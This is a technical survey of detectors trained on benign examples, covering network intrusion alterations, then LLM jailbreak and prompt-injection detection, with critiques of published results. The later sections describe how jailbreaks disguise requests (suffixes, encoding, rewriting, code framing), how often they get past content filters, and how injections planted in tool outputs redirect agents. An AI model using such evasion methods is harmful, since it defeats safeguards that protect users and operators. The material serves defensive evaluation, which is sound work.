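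On a smart bulb, the detector caught only 28% of altered port-scan windows and 24% of altered service-detection windows. Bunzel and Siwakoti suggest that the autoencoder's reconstructions of this altered traffic may resemble those of benign traffic. These cases have little effect on the overall detection rate because they are rare in the data. The detector missed 111 windows in total, so the two scenarios can contain at most about 154 windows, or 0.4% of the adversarial set. A defender with many such bulbs would see a much lower detection rate.

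#### Whether the clean windows include ordinary attacks

Unless the clean windows include ordinary attacks, these results don't show that the detector can tell altered attacks from unaltered ones. The clean windows probably do include them. Bunzel and Siwakoti made one adversarial window from each malicious window, and the clean and adversarial sets are the same size in both experiments, as we would expect if the clean set consisted of the malicious windows before alteration. The clean score for spoofing also suggests this, although the paper describes the clean windows as benign.

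The detector flagged only two of the 39,058 clean windows, so their exact mixture doesn't matter much. Even if just 1,000 of them were ordinary attacks, it flagged at most 0.2% of those attacks. I therefore read the result as separation, at least for the three types of attack tested. The study left out the dataset's four types of flooding attack. Packets in a flood arrive unusually close together, so the reconstruction error might be concentrated in the timing columns even though nobody altered the traffic to fool a model.

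#### Whether the altered windows evade the base classifier

There is another reason to doubt the adversarial windows. An attack has to lower its reconstruction error to get past this base classifier, but the attack formula printed by Bunzel and Siwakoti moves each timing bit in the direction that raises the error. This could be a misprint, though they also report that the error peaked at a change of 0.5, the size they chose as best for evasion.

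The localisation scores support the same conclusion. Suppose a clean camera window has a total error of 100, of which 3.7 is in the timing columns. If the error in the other columns stays at 96.3, $S$ can reach 0.32 only if the timing error rises to about 45, which brings the total to about 142. The error in the other columns can't have fallen much, because the attacker doesn't touch them and the autoencoder rebuilds each pixel from a small patch around it. The base classifier would then be more likely to flag the altered window than the original. The paper doesn't report how many altered windows the base classifier passed, which step 1 of the test procedure checks.

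The altered windows also contain values that no packet can have. Every pixel starts as 0 or 1, and the attack adds or subtracts 0.5 and clips the result to that range, so every bit that changes becomes 0.5. The residual detector received the images in this form, before any conversion back into packets. An autoencoder trained only on zeros and ones may well reconstruct these values badly, and a rule that checked for 0.5 would do even better than the detector.

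#### The timing autoencoder

Bunzel and Siwakoti's other detector avoids this problem because it reads saved packet recordings. It takes the 32 timing bits from each packet in a window of 235 consecutive packets, 7,520 bits in all, and passes them through a small autoencoder trained on clean windows. It flags a window if the reconstruction error is above the 99th percentile of errors on clean windows. It flagged 98.6% of altered windows and almost no clean ones.

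Saving the traffic had already undone most of the attack's effect on the base classifier, so the inputs in this test are realistic, but few of them evade the classifier. The altered windows also went through an extra conversion from image to packets. The paper doesn't mention converting the clean windows the same way, so the detector may partly be recognising traces of the conversion.

#### The cost of building around one attack

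Both detectors depend on knowing what PANDA alters, and Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detectors. They propose also watching other groups of features, with a separate autoencoder for each group, such as ports or packet lengths.

That would cover more alterations, but it would also make the detectors less specific. If each of five autoencoders flags 1% of benign windows, together they could flag up to 5%. Ordinary attacks would also trigger them. A port scan contacts an unusual range of ports, so a model that monitors ports would tend to flag it even if unaltered. Together, detectors covering every group of features would amount to a general anomaly detector. The timing detectors can separate altered attacks from ordinary ones only because PANDA disturbs a feature that the ordinary attacks in the study mostly don't.

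### A verdict that changes when the input is slightly transformed

A different approach is to change the input slightly and check whether the base classifier's output changes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced the best-known version, for images. The detector makes simplified copies of an image, one with fewer colour levels and one with neighbouring pixels smoothed together. It compares the classifier's output on each copy with its output on the original and flags the image if the difference is too large.

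The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities between the input and its simplified copy. Suppose a classifier assigns an adversarial attack a 95% probability of being benign and assigns the simplified copy 20%. The benign probability falls by 0.75 and the malicious probability rises by 0.75, so the score is 1.5 out of a possible 2. An ordinary attack that goes from 2% benign to 5% benign scores 0.06. Unlike a benign-only anomaly score, this score can be low for ordinary attacks, because the classifier classifies them as malicious both before and after simplification.

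The method assumes that the alteration is delicate enough for the transformation to undo it, so choosing a transformation means guessing what kind of alteration the attacker will make. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) explains that reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels. Other kinds of alteration may survive both, and an attacker who knows the transformations can look for one that does. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) instead uses a mask that slides across the image, and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes as the mask covers each part. According to *AEGIS* (2026), most detectors of this type still rely on a few instability measures, which makes it harder to catch alterations that fit the meaning of the scene.

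#### A noise test in the worked example

The simplest transformation is random noise. In the earlier example with one number per input, the base classifier classifies every input above 3 as malicious, and the adversarial attacks lie between 2.6 and 2.9. Suppose the detector makes many copies of each input, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each copy, and flags the input if at least 10% of the copies are classified differently from the original. It then flags any input within about 0.64 of the boundary.

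| Kind of input | Benign-only detector flags | Noise test flags |
|---|---|---|
| Benign input | 0.99% | 0.90% |
| Ordinary attack | 99.97% | 0.90% |
| Adversarial attack | 100% | 100% |

The noise test relies on attackers stopping as soon as they cross the boundary. When they do, it appears to do what the defender wanted. If they continued until their inputs lay between 2.0 and 2.3, it would flag none of those inputs.

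The noise test also doesn't detect alteration as such. It flags 90% of the few ordinary attacks that the classifier misses, because they too lie just below 3. In this example it fails step 5 of the test procedure, because the classifier and the noise test together block everything above 2.36, which the classifier could do alone with a lower threshold. With many features, adding the noise test is no longer identical to lowering the threshold, because the noise test measures how far an input is from the boundary in feature space, while the threshold applies to the classifier's score. A defender should still compare the two before adding a noise test.

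#### Transformations for data other than images

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat with fewer colours, but it is harder to say which changes to a network flow are harmless. For example, rounding a port number to the nearest hundred makes it a different port. This may partly explain why rounding and smoothing gave such uneven results on the industrial data in the previous section.

Saving traffic as a packet recording is a transformation that does suit network data, and it undid most of the effect of Bunzel and Siwakoti's alterations. But a defender can't use it as a test, because traffic that reaches the classifier over a real network already has the timings of real packets, so it no longer contains any alteration that the conversion would remove.

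### Disagreement between models

An alteration designed to fool one model may fool another model less, or in a different way. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses this idea by pairing models that perform different tasks on the same input and checking whether their outputs are consistent. Every pair reached an AUC above 0.85 when the attacker targeted one of the two models, and most exceeded 0.95.

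The paper found that pairs of models with similar architectures worked best, although we might expect an attack to be easier to detect when it affects only one of them. An attack on one model also disturbed the other, which made their outputs contradict each other more. Larger alterations were also easier to detect. The method assumes that the attacker isn't trying to make the two outputs agree.

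### Disagreement between a model and the data

*MANDA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which did poorly on the industrial data in the previous section, was designed for network intrusion detection. It compares the classifier's output with the structure of the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues reason that an altered attack has to cross the classifier's boundary but must remain an attack, so it should still lie close to other attacks. The classifier then labels it benign even though its neighbours suggest it is malicious.

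MANDA combines two scores:

1. A cluster check spreads the labels of known benign inputs and ordinary attacks to nearby points, on the principle that points in the same cluster belong to the same class. This gives class probabilities $p$ for a new input, to compare with the classifier's probabilities $q$.
2. A noise test adds random noise to the input many times and measures how much the classifier's probabilities vary. It is there for attacks in places where the benign and malicious clusters overlap and the neighbours can't settle the matter.

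The score for the cluster check is

$$\lVert p \rVert + \lVert q \rVert - \lVert p + q \rVert,$$

where $\lVert p \rVert$ is the length of $p$ as a vector. Two arrows that point the same way add up to one as long as both together, so the score is zero. The more they diverge, the shorter their sum and the higher the score. If the cluster check gives an input a 90% probability of being malicious and the classifier gives it 1%, the score is 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.59. For an ordinary attack that both recognise, it is almost zero.

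The cluster check needs labelled ordinary attacks, as ADA did in the previous section. The logistic regression that combines the two scores has to train on adversarial examples as well.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested MANDA on two intrusion datasets. They altered only numerical features that don't affect what the traffic does, kept related features consistent, and on NSL-KDD limited each change to 5% of the feature's range. The three attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a version that repeats it in small steps (BIM), and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). On NSL-KDD, these attacks cut the base classifier's accuracy from 91% to 64%, 59% and 43%. The table gives results in the same order.

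| Detector | NSL-KDD: adversarial inputs caught when 5% of clean inputs are flagged | CICIDS2017: clean inputs flagged when 95% of adversarial inputs are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster check alone | 94%, 98%, 98% | 9.1%, 9.4%, 3.8% |
| Noise test alone | 17%, 28%, 71% | 83%, 83%, 19% |
| Both combined | 93%, 98%, 96% | 6.7%, 7.0%, 2.5% |

The cluster check contributes most of the detector's performance. Adding the noise test reduced false alarms on CICIDS2017 by about a quarter to a third but didn't help on NSL-KDD at this threshold. A defender who has examples of ordinary attacks but no adversarial ones could therefore use the cluster check alone and lose fairly little performance. The noise test did especially badly on CICIDS2017 because its classifier distinguishes many types of attack. Some classes lie close together and others far apart, so no single amount of noise suits every boundary.

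"Clean" explicitly covers both benign traffic and unaltered attacks here, so these results are better evidence of separation than most in this field. However, they combine the two kinds of clean input into one rate. If a fifth of the clean inputs were unaltered attacks, a detector could flag a quarter of those and no benign traffic, and its combined rate would be 5%. Even a quarter is far below what we would expect from a detector that simply recognises attacks.

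The weak point is the assumption that an altered attack stays near other attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that an input far from the malicious cluster and close to the benign one is no longer an attack, so it doesn't count as a successful adversarial example. But traffic is harmful because of what it does, and the recorded features capture only part of that. A slow password-guessing attack, for example, could have the same packet counts and timings as a normal login. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) retested MANDA on three datasets and found that MANDA's AUC fell in most cases when the alterations kept the traffic looking natural, once from 0.92 to 0.76.

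### Tuning the signals to the attack

Since each signal suits some alterations better than others, a defender might combine several. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, tried this on network traffic with six classifiers and three signals:

- entropy, which is high when the classifiers' combined verdict is uncertain
- disagreement, which is high when the classifiers give different probabilities
- an anomaly score, which measures the distance from benign training data.

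The detector's score is a weighted sum of the three. Olukola and Rahimi generated altered inputs with seven methods and searched for the weights that gave the highest AUC, first for all the methods together, then for each separately. They also built a two-stage version, which uses the anomaly score to guess the category of the alteration, then applies that category's weights. One category contains methods that follow or estimate a classifier's gradient. The other contains "injection", which adds random noise to every feature, and "morphing", which shifts every feature by a fixed amount.

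| Alteration | Best weights (entropy, disagreement, anomaly) | AUC, generic weights | AUC, own weights | AUC, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26, 0.53, 0.21 | 0.545 | 0.743 | 0.943 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.31, 0.43, 0.26 | 0.565 | 0.748 | 0.945 |
| Injection | 0.43, 0.36, 0.21 | 0.652 | 0.896 | 0.966 |
| Morphing | 0.45, 0.01, 0.53 | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.971 |
| Average of all seven | | 0.579 | 0.771 | 0.942 |

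The generic weights were nearly useless except against morphing. Their average AUC on the other attacks was 0.51, which is close to chance. Disagreement was the most useful signal against FGSM but contributed almost nothing against morphing, so no single set of weights could do well on both. Much of the timing detectors' performance also came from knowing the attack. Here that knowledge comes from training on adversarial examples, and Olukola and Rahimi say they don't know how the system would perform on a kind of alteration it wasn't trained on.

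I would rely more on the comparison between generic and attack-specific weights than on the 0.942. The attack-specific weights are supposed to be the best available for each method, and they reach 0.743 for FGSM. The two-stage version could hardly do better than that if it applied the same weights to clean and altered inputs. To reach 0.943, it would have to use different weights for each, and the paper doesn't show that it does.

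The results at a fixed threshold are also much worse than expected from the AUC. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold to flag 10% of clean inputs, and the system then flagged 2.4% of FGSM inputs. A detector with those two rates can't have an AUC above about 0.90. A shortcut in the full system may explain the discrepancy. The system passes an input without computing a score if the six classifiers confidently agree on it. This would lower both rates, but it would also let through any altered input on which all six confidently agree.

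Many of these inputs may not have been adversarial attacks, because an ordinary ensemble of the same six classifiers still classified about 95% of the FGSM inputs correctly. A detector therefore had few successful evasions to find. The test set consists of benign and altered inputs, and the paper gives no separate flag rate for unaltered attacks. The generic weights put half of the total on distance from benign data, which is the signal most likely to flag unaltered attacks.

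## Detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection from benign examples

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests already acts as a base classifier, since it answers some prompts and refuses others. A jailbreak is a harmful request reworded, or wrapped in extra text, so that the chatbot answers it. Developers often try to catch jailbreaks with a detector fitted to benign prompts. As with malware and network traffic, the difficulty is that plainly harmful requests also differ from benign prompts.

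| Kind of prompt | Counterpart in earlier sections | What the chatbot usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | Benign input | Answers |
| Harmless prompt that sounds harmful | Benign input | Answers, but sometimes refuses by mistake |
| Plainly harmful request | Ordinary attack | Refuses |
| Jailbreak | Adversarial attack | Answers |

Benign-only training is appealing because jailbreaks keep changing. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on labelled jailbreaks from a single month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions largely fixed this, because most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones, but retraining doesn't help with a completely new kind.

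They also split a jailbreak into an exploit, which is the wording that gets past the chatbot's training, and a payload, which is the harmful request itself. A detector may respond to either part. If it responds to the payload, it will also flag a payload sent without an exploit.

The second method tests the exploit directly. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the system removes the payload, attaches the rest to several other harmful questions, and checks whether the chatbot now answers them. A plainly harmful request contains no exploit, so the chatbot still refuses the other questions. Without training on any jailbreaks, the method missed 4.1% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. It relies instead on knowledge of how jailbreaks work, namely that people reuse the same exploit for many requests, so it would miss an exploit that works for only one.

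### When the detector repeats the refusal or the content filter

A detector that flags plainly harmful requests duplicates the chatbot's refusals, but it can still be useful. *HARC* (2026) found that in some layers of two language models, the internal signal for "this is harmful" is separate from the signal for "refuse". A jailbreak might therefore suppress the refusal but leave the harm signal intact. A detector that recognises harm would then catch jailbreaks that the chatbot answers. As in the redundancy test, its value depends on how much it catches among the prompts that the rest of the system lets through.

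The rest of the system often includes a content filter, a separate model that checks prompts, answers or both. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, argue that a jailbreak should count as successful only if it produces a harmful answer and the filter catches neither the prompt nor the answer. They tested ten attack methods and found that at least one filter could detect nearly all of them.

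The PAIR attack, which uses another language model to keep rewriting the request, got harmful answers from Mistral-7B in 94% of attempts. But Llama Guard, a content filter from Meta, missed only 9% of the attempts at both stages. If Llama Guard is already in place, a new detector that catches 90% of PAIR prompts may add nothing.

A detector's usefulness also depends on the filter already in place, so a detector that is redundant behind one filter could be valuable behind another. CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises the request as a programming task, got past Llama Guard in 20% of attempts on the same chatbot and past OpenAI's moderation service in 64%.

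Mistaking a harmful request for a jailbreak matters most when the operator acts on the label. For example, the operator might suspend someone's account for trying to defeat the safeguards when they only made a harmful request.

### When catching harm in any form is enough

Some operators want to block harmful prompts whether or not they are disguised. For them, a detector that flags anything unlike safe text may be a reasonable choice.

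In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector from about 40,000 safe prompts. Three language encoders turn each prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The detector measures where the prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours in the safe set, and a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture learns which measurements are typical of safe prompts.

At a threshold that catches 95% of offensive posts, the SVM version flagged 2.0% of safe prompts on the OffensEval dataset and 3.5% on the Davidson dataset. The paper compares these rates with 75.2% and 61.7% for what it calls the best baseline, but its results table shows that Google's Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, did better than that baseline, at 51.7% and 10.7%.

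These low rates may partly reflect writing style. The two datasets consist of tweets, while the safe prompts are instructions to a chatbot, so a harmless tweet might also look unusual. The paper's results were worse on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. At the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts, the false-positive rate was 22% for the Gaussian mixture and 25% for the SVM.

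Two of the four neighbour measurements also depend on the other prompts in the same test batch, so the detector could behave differently on live traffic, where nearly all prompts are benign.

Ganguly and colleagues also describe their detector as a defence against jailbreaks, though much of their evidence concerns undisguised harmful requests. Two of their benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are collections of such requests, which researchers often disguise to make jailbreaks. Even on these, the SVM version had false-positive rates of 17% on AdvBench and 59% on HarmBench at 95% detection. PAIR rewrites requests as fluent prose, which counts against their reasoning that a jailbreak must depart from natural language to work. An operator can fairly judge this detector as a harm filter by comparing it with existing filters at the same false-positive rate.

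### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track how a prompt's neighbours change as a language model processes it. The model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word). They propose that a jailbreak starts near harmful requests and drifts towards benign ones in the deeper layers, often crossing back and forth on the way.

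The method, MTK for short, works as follows:

1. Collect 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly harmful ones as a reference bank. A quarter of the benign prompts are harmless ones that sound harmful.
2. Run them all through the language model and record the hidden state of each prompt's last token at every layer.
3. Do the same for a new prompt. At each layer, sort the 1,600 reference prompts from nearest to farthest and average the positions of the ten nearest benign ones.
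4. Put the averages from all the layers in order, which gives a sequence of ranks.
5. Fit an isolation forest to the sequences of benign prompts, and flag a new prompt if its sequence is too unusual.

For a single layer, let $m_j$ be the number of harmful reference prompts that are nearer than the $j$-th nearest benign one. With $k$ benign neighbours, the average rank is

$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j.$$

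If the ten nearest reference prompts are all benign, $r$ is 5.5. If 20 harmful prompts are nearer than any benign one, $r$ is 25.5.

The formula also shows that MTK isn't a benign-only method, even though its isolation forest is fitted only to benign sequences. Without harmful reference prompts, every $m_j$ is zero, so every prompt gets the value 5.5 at every layer and the detector can't tell them apart. ADA, which estimates a separate density for each class, fails in the same way when the malicious class is missing.

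#### Detection and false-positive rates

On Llama-2-7B, an older Meta chatbot, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks made with GCG, a method that appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. It also flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. SelfDefend, a detector that uses another language model to judge prompts, caught 99% of the jailbreaks but flagged 55% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

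The 2% rate would probably be higher on similar prompts from other sources, because OR-Bench supplied both the test prompts and 200 of the benign reference prompts. Zhang and colleagues also added such prompts to the other detectors' training data. SelfDefend's rate then fell to 26%, and several other detectors caught fewer jailbreaks, so the extra prompts can't explain all of MTK's advantage.

Across ten kinds of jailbreak on Llama-2, MTK had an average AUC of 0.94. Detection drops quickly when the operator allows fewer false alarms. In a separate test on GCG, MTK caught 93% of jailbreaks at a 5% false-positive rate, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%.

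#### How it treats plainly harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues want MTK to flag plainly harmful requests along with jailbreaks. In their plots, these requests stay close to the harmful reference prompts from layer to layer. Their ranks are therefore much higher than those of benign prompts, so an isolation forest fitted to benign sequences should flag them. The main experiments don't report a flag rate for plainly harmful requests, so we can't tell whether MTK flags jailbreaks more often than it flags these requests.

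Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, come closest to measuring this. They put each of 850 harmful requests into a jailbreak called SAA, which combines a fixed template with a suffix found by automated search, and ran MTK on the prompts with and without the suffix. They set the threshold to target 5% false positives on real users' prompts.

| Language model | Flagged with the suffix | Flagged without the suffix |
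|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.8% | 6.7% |

On both Llama models, MTK caught nearly all the less disguised prompts and missed most of the fully disguised ones. A jailbreak detector most needs to catch the fully disguised prompts, because a chatbot is more likely to refuse the others. The comparison is only approximate, because the less disguised prompts apparently kept the template when the suffix was removed, so they were not plain requests. The suffixes also came from other prompts, so some may not have jailbroken the chatbot.

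Tehabsim and colleagues found that SAA prompts had even fewer harmful neighbours than benign prompts did on every model except Mistral. MTK can flag a prompt for looking too benign, but the prompts it missed scored just below the threshold. On Llama-2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the original SAA prompts from 11% to 100%.

### Treating plainly harmful requests as expected

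A detector can instead learn what both harmless and harmful prompts look like, and flag whatever resembles neither. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) does this with Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which applies the two-centre rule from the earlier worked example to a language model.

RTV calibrates on 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, with no jailbreaks. At each of three layers, it subtracts one group's average hidden state from the other's, which gives a direction associated with refusal. It then measures how closely the hidden states of a prompt's last five tokens align with that direction. The result is 15 numbers, one for each token at each layer, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint.

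The detector computes the fingerprint's distance from the harmless cluster and from the harmful cluster, allowing for how widely each cluster spreads in each direction. The score is the smaller of the two distances:

$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\, d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big).$$

RTV flags a prompt if $M(x)$ is above the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. A plainly harmful request lies close to the harmful cluster, so it passes. In the test set, the median score was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts. The chatbot or a content filter still has to stop the harmful requests, because RTV lets them through by design.

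Derya and Sunar tested nine standard kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3-8B, with 50 prompts of each.

| Jailbreak | How it disguises the request | Detected by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| SAA | Template and optimised suffix | 100% |
| DrAttack | Splits it into parts | 100% |
| Puzzler | Gives indirect clues | 100% |
| Zulu | Translates it | 100% |
| Base64 | Encodes it as a string of characters | 100% |
| IJP | Uses templates collected from the internet | 96% |
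| GCG | Adds an optimised suffix | 88% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a readable template | 72% |
| PAIR | Rewrites it in natural language | 58% |

These results are good evidence that a detector can separate jailbreaks from plainly harmful requests without training on jailbreaks. The detector does worst on jailbreaks that disguise the request in readable text, which are probably closer to ordinary harmless prompts. JBShield, an earlier detector calibrated on 30 examples of each kind of jailbreak, caught 97% of AutoDAN prompts and 77% of PAIR prompts.

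The perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 need a different check, which is to run harmless prompts through the same translation and encoding. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, a set of English instructions, so a harmless question in Zulu might also lie far from both clusters. If it does, RTV is detecting an unfamiliar language.

Two other detectors also treat a plainly harmful request as normal. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) starts with a content filter trained on natural unsafe prompts and flags inputs unlike that training data. It caught at least 992 of 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten kinds. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates a prompt's goal from its framing, then looks for unusual framings. It compares framings with benign data, but a harmful request in ordinary wording should still look normal because the detector ignores the goal. That depends on separating goal from framing cleanly,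 which can't be learned from benign prompts alone.

### How calibration and reference data change the result

The quality of a detector's threshold depends on the benign prompts used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then tested it on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users.

The next table shows what happened, along with detection rates after they reset the threshold on real users' prompts. The rates are averages over twelve sets of jailbreaks. The last column is for a simple harm classifier, a logistic regression trained to tell MTK's 800 benign reference prompts from its 800 harmful ones.

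| Language model | False positives on real prompts, Dolly threshold | MTK detection at 5% | MTK detection at 1% | Harm classifier at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% | 18.8% |

On Llama-2, the Dolly threshold gave nearly five times as many false alarms as intended. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of jailbreaks MTK caught from 96.5% to 57.0%.

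One reason is that 300 of MTK's benign reference prompts also came from Dolly, so MTK scores other Dolly prompts as especially normal. Equally small calibration samples from ToxicChat gave lower false-positive rates, so the small sample size wasn't the cause. The other detectors in the study had similar trouble. On a second set of real users' prompts, the Dolly threshold produced a false-positive rate above the 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

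The harm classifier, which had only learned to recognise harmful requests, caught more jailbreaks than MTK on three of the four chatbots at the 1% target, though MTK did better on three of the four at 5%. An operator with MTK's reference bank should try the simple classifier before building anything more elaborate.

Changing the reference bank can have opposite effects on different models. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in the SAA format, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other jailbreaks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same prompts with ordinary harmful ones had little effect on Llama-3, so the SAA format caused the change there.

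With the test prompts and everything else fixed, MTK's detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random draw of the reference bank. The average AUC barely reflects this variation. A developer who reports results from one reference bank may have had a lucky draw, and the published configuration ranked first or second of 50 by average AUC on all four models.

### Prompt injection

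An AI agent reads emails, web pages and database records while it carries out a task. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's request. The user means no harm, and the planted text may contain nothing harmful in itself. For example, "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is a normal request when it comes from the user, but an attack when a stranger plants it in a calendar entry.

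The three kinds of input therefore differ from those for jailbreaks. A benign input is a tool output, such as the result of an email search or database lookup, that contains no planted instructions. The closest equivalent to an ordinary attack is an injection that the agent ignores, and an adversarial attack is one that it follows. The agent acts as the base classifier by deciding which instructions to follow. A content filter can't do this because neither kind of injection has to look harmful.

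*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) uses separate written criteria for injections, jailbreaks and harmful content. A text is an injection if it is meant to redirect the original task, a jailbreak if it is meant to bypass safeguards to obtain unsafe content, and harmful if it gives substantive help with harmful behaviour. An email that quotes bomb-making instructions could be harmful without being an injection.

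*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) scores successful and unsuccessful injections separately against the same 1,000 benign inputs to test whether a detector responds to the presence of an injection or to the agent being taken over. An injection counts as successful only if the agent visibly does what the attacker asked, so quoting the injection or warning the user about it doesn't count.

A poor choice of benign examples can undermine even a detector trained on injections. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines small classifiers that take an agent's hidden states as input. In the usual test, the benign examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so they also differ from the injections in position, length and formatting. Simple statistics about the conversation, computed without the hidden states, reached AUCs of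 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for the classifiers. A detector that learns such cues raises false alarms on harmless text that contains them.

#### Fifteen detectors on benign tool outputs

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the tool outputs that agents read. The agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without any language model or attacker, so the resulting 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench are certain to be benign. He then planted instructions in the data, repeated the calls and labelled any output that changed as "injected".

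These detectors were not trained only on benign data, but their results show how much detection depends on what counts as normal. The table lists five of them, and its last three columns show the share of injections each caught when the threshold allows 1% false positives, including on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code.

| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
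|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% |

Across all fifteen, false-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. The share of tasks blocked is a better measure of the harm from false positives than the share of outputs flagged, because one false alarm can stop a whole task. An AgentDojo task has about 3.5 outputs, so a detector that flags 30% of them at random would block about 71% of tasks, close to the share that ProtectAI v2 blocked.

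False-positive rates on ordinary text don't reliably predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. A benign-only detector fitted to prose would probably also flag too many tool outputs, which are full of field names, brackets and short confirmations. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% at its normal threshold. Liu's replay method would give a defender suitable benign data with little effort, although the data would be less varied than a real inbox.

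Detection carried over badly from one benchmark to another. PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA, and its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Its training data also included most of the attacks used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of those from its training data and 56% of the others. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on similar-looking documents with planted instructions. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack text in the training data he could check.

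Injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of these on BIPIA, the next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%. Such an instruction is suspicious only when compared with the user's request. Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request along with each tool output. The models caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, but also missed most of the harmless ones on BIPIA. Liu had asked them whether the text was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested, and told them not to flag ordinary requests between people.

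## Keeping the detector as a second opinion

A detector that can't tell an adversarial attack from an ordinary one may still be worth running, because most defenders want to stop both. Its value depends on how it handles the attacks that the base classifier misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{classifier misses}) \times P(\text{detector misses} \mid \text{classifier misses}).$$

Suppose the classifier misses 5% of attacks. If the detector misses 60% of those, 3% of attacks get past both models. If the detector misses all of them, 5% still get through, no matter how many other attacks it flags.

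Zaro's port scans are the best evidence for keeping the detector as a second opinion. The isolation forest trained only on benign traffic flagged six times as many of them as a classifier trained on other attacks did. But it flagged almost no password guessing or flooding, so a defender can't rely on it to catch attacks in general.

The case against keeping the detector is mostly the cost of inspecting false alarms. In the earlier example with 100,000 inputs, adding the detector produced about 17 false alarms for each extra attack caught. At that rate, the detector is worth keeping if an undetected attack costs more than 17 inspections, as many break-ins do. This holds even if the detector doesn't recognise alteration, provided someone carries out the inspections and a stricter classifier wouldn't catch the same attacks at lower cost.

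### The disagreement rule

With two models there are four possible pairs of verdicts.

| Classifier | Detector | What the input may be |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Normal | A benign input, or an attack that both models miss |
| Benign | Anomalous | An adversarial attack, an ordinary attack that the classifier missed, or an unusual benign input |
| Malicious | Anomalous | An ordinary attack, or an unusual benign input |
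| Malicious | Normal | An ordinary attack that resembles benign data, or a false alarm by the classifier |

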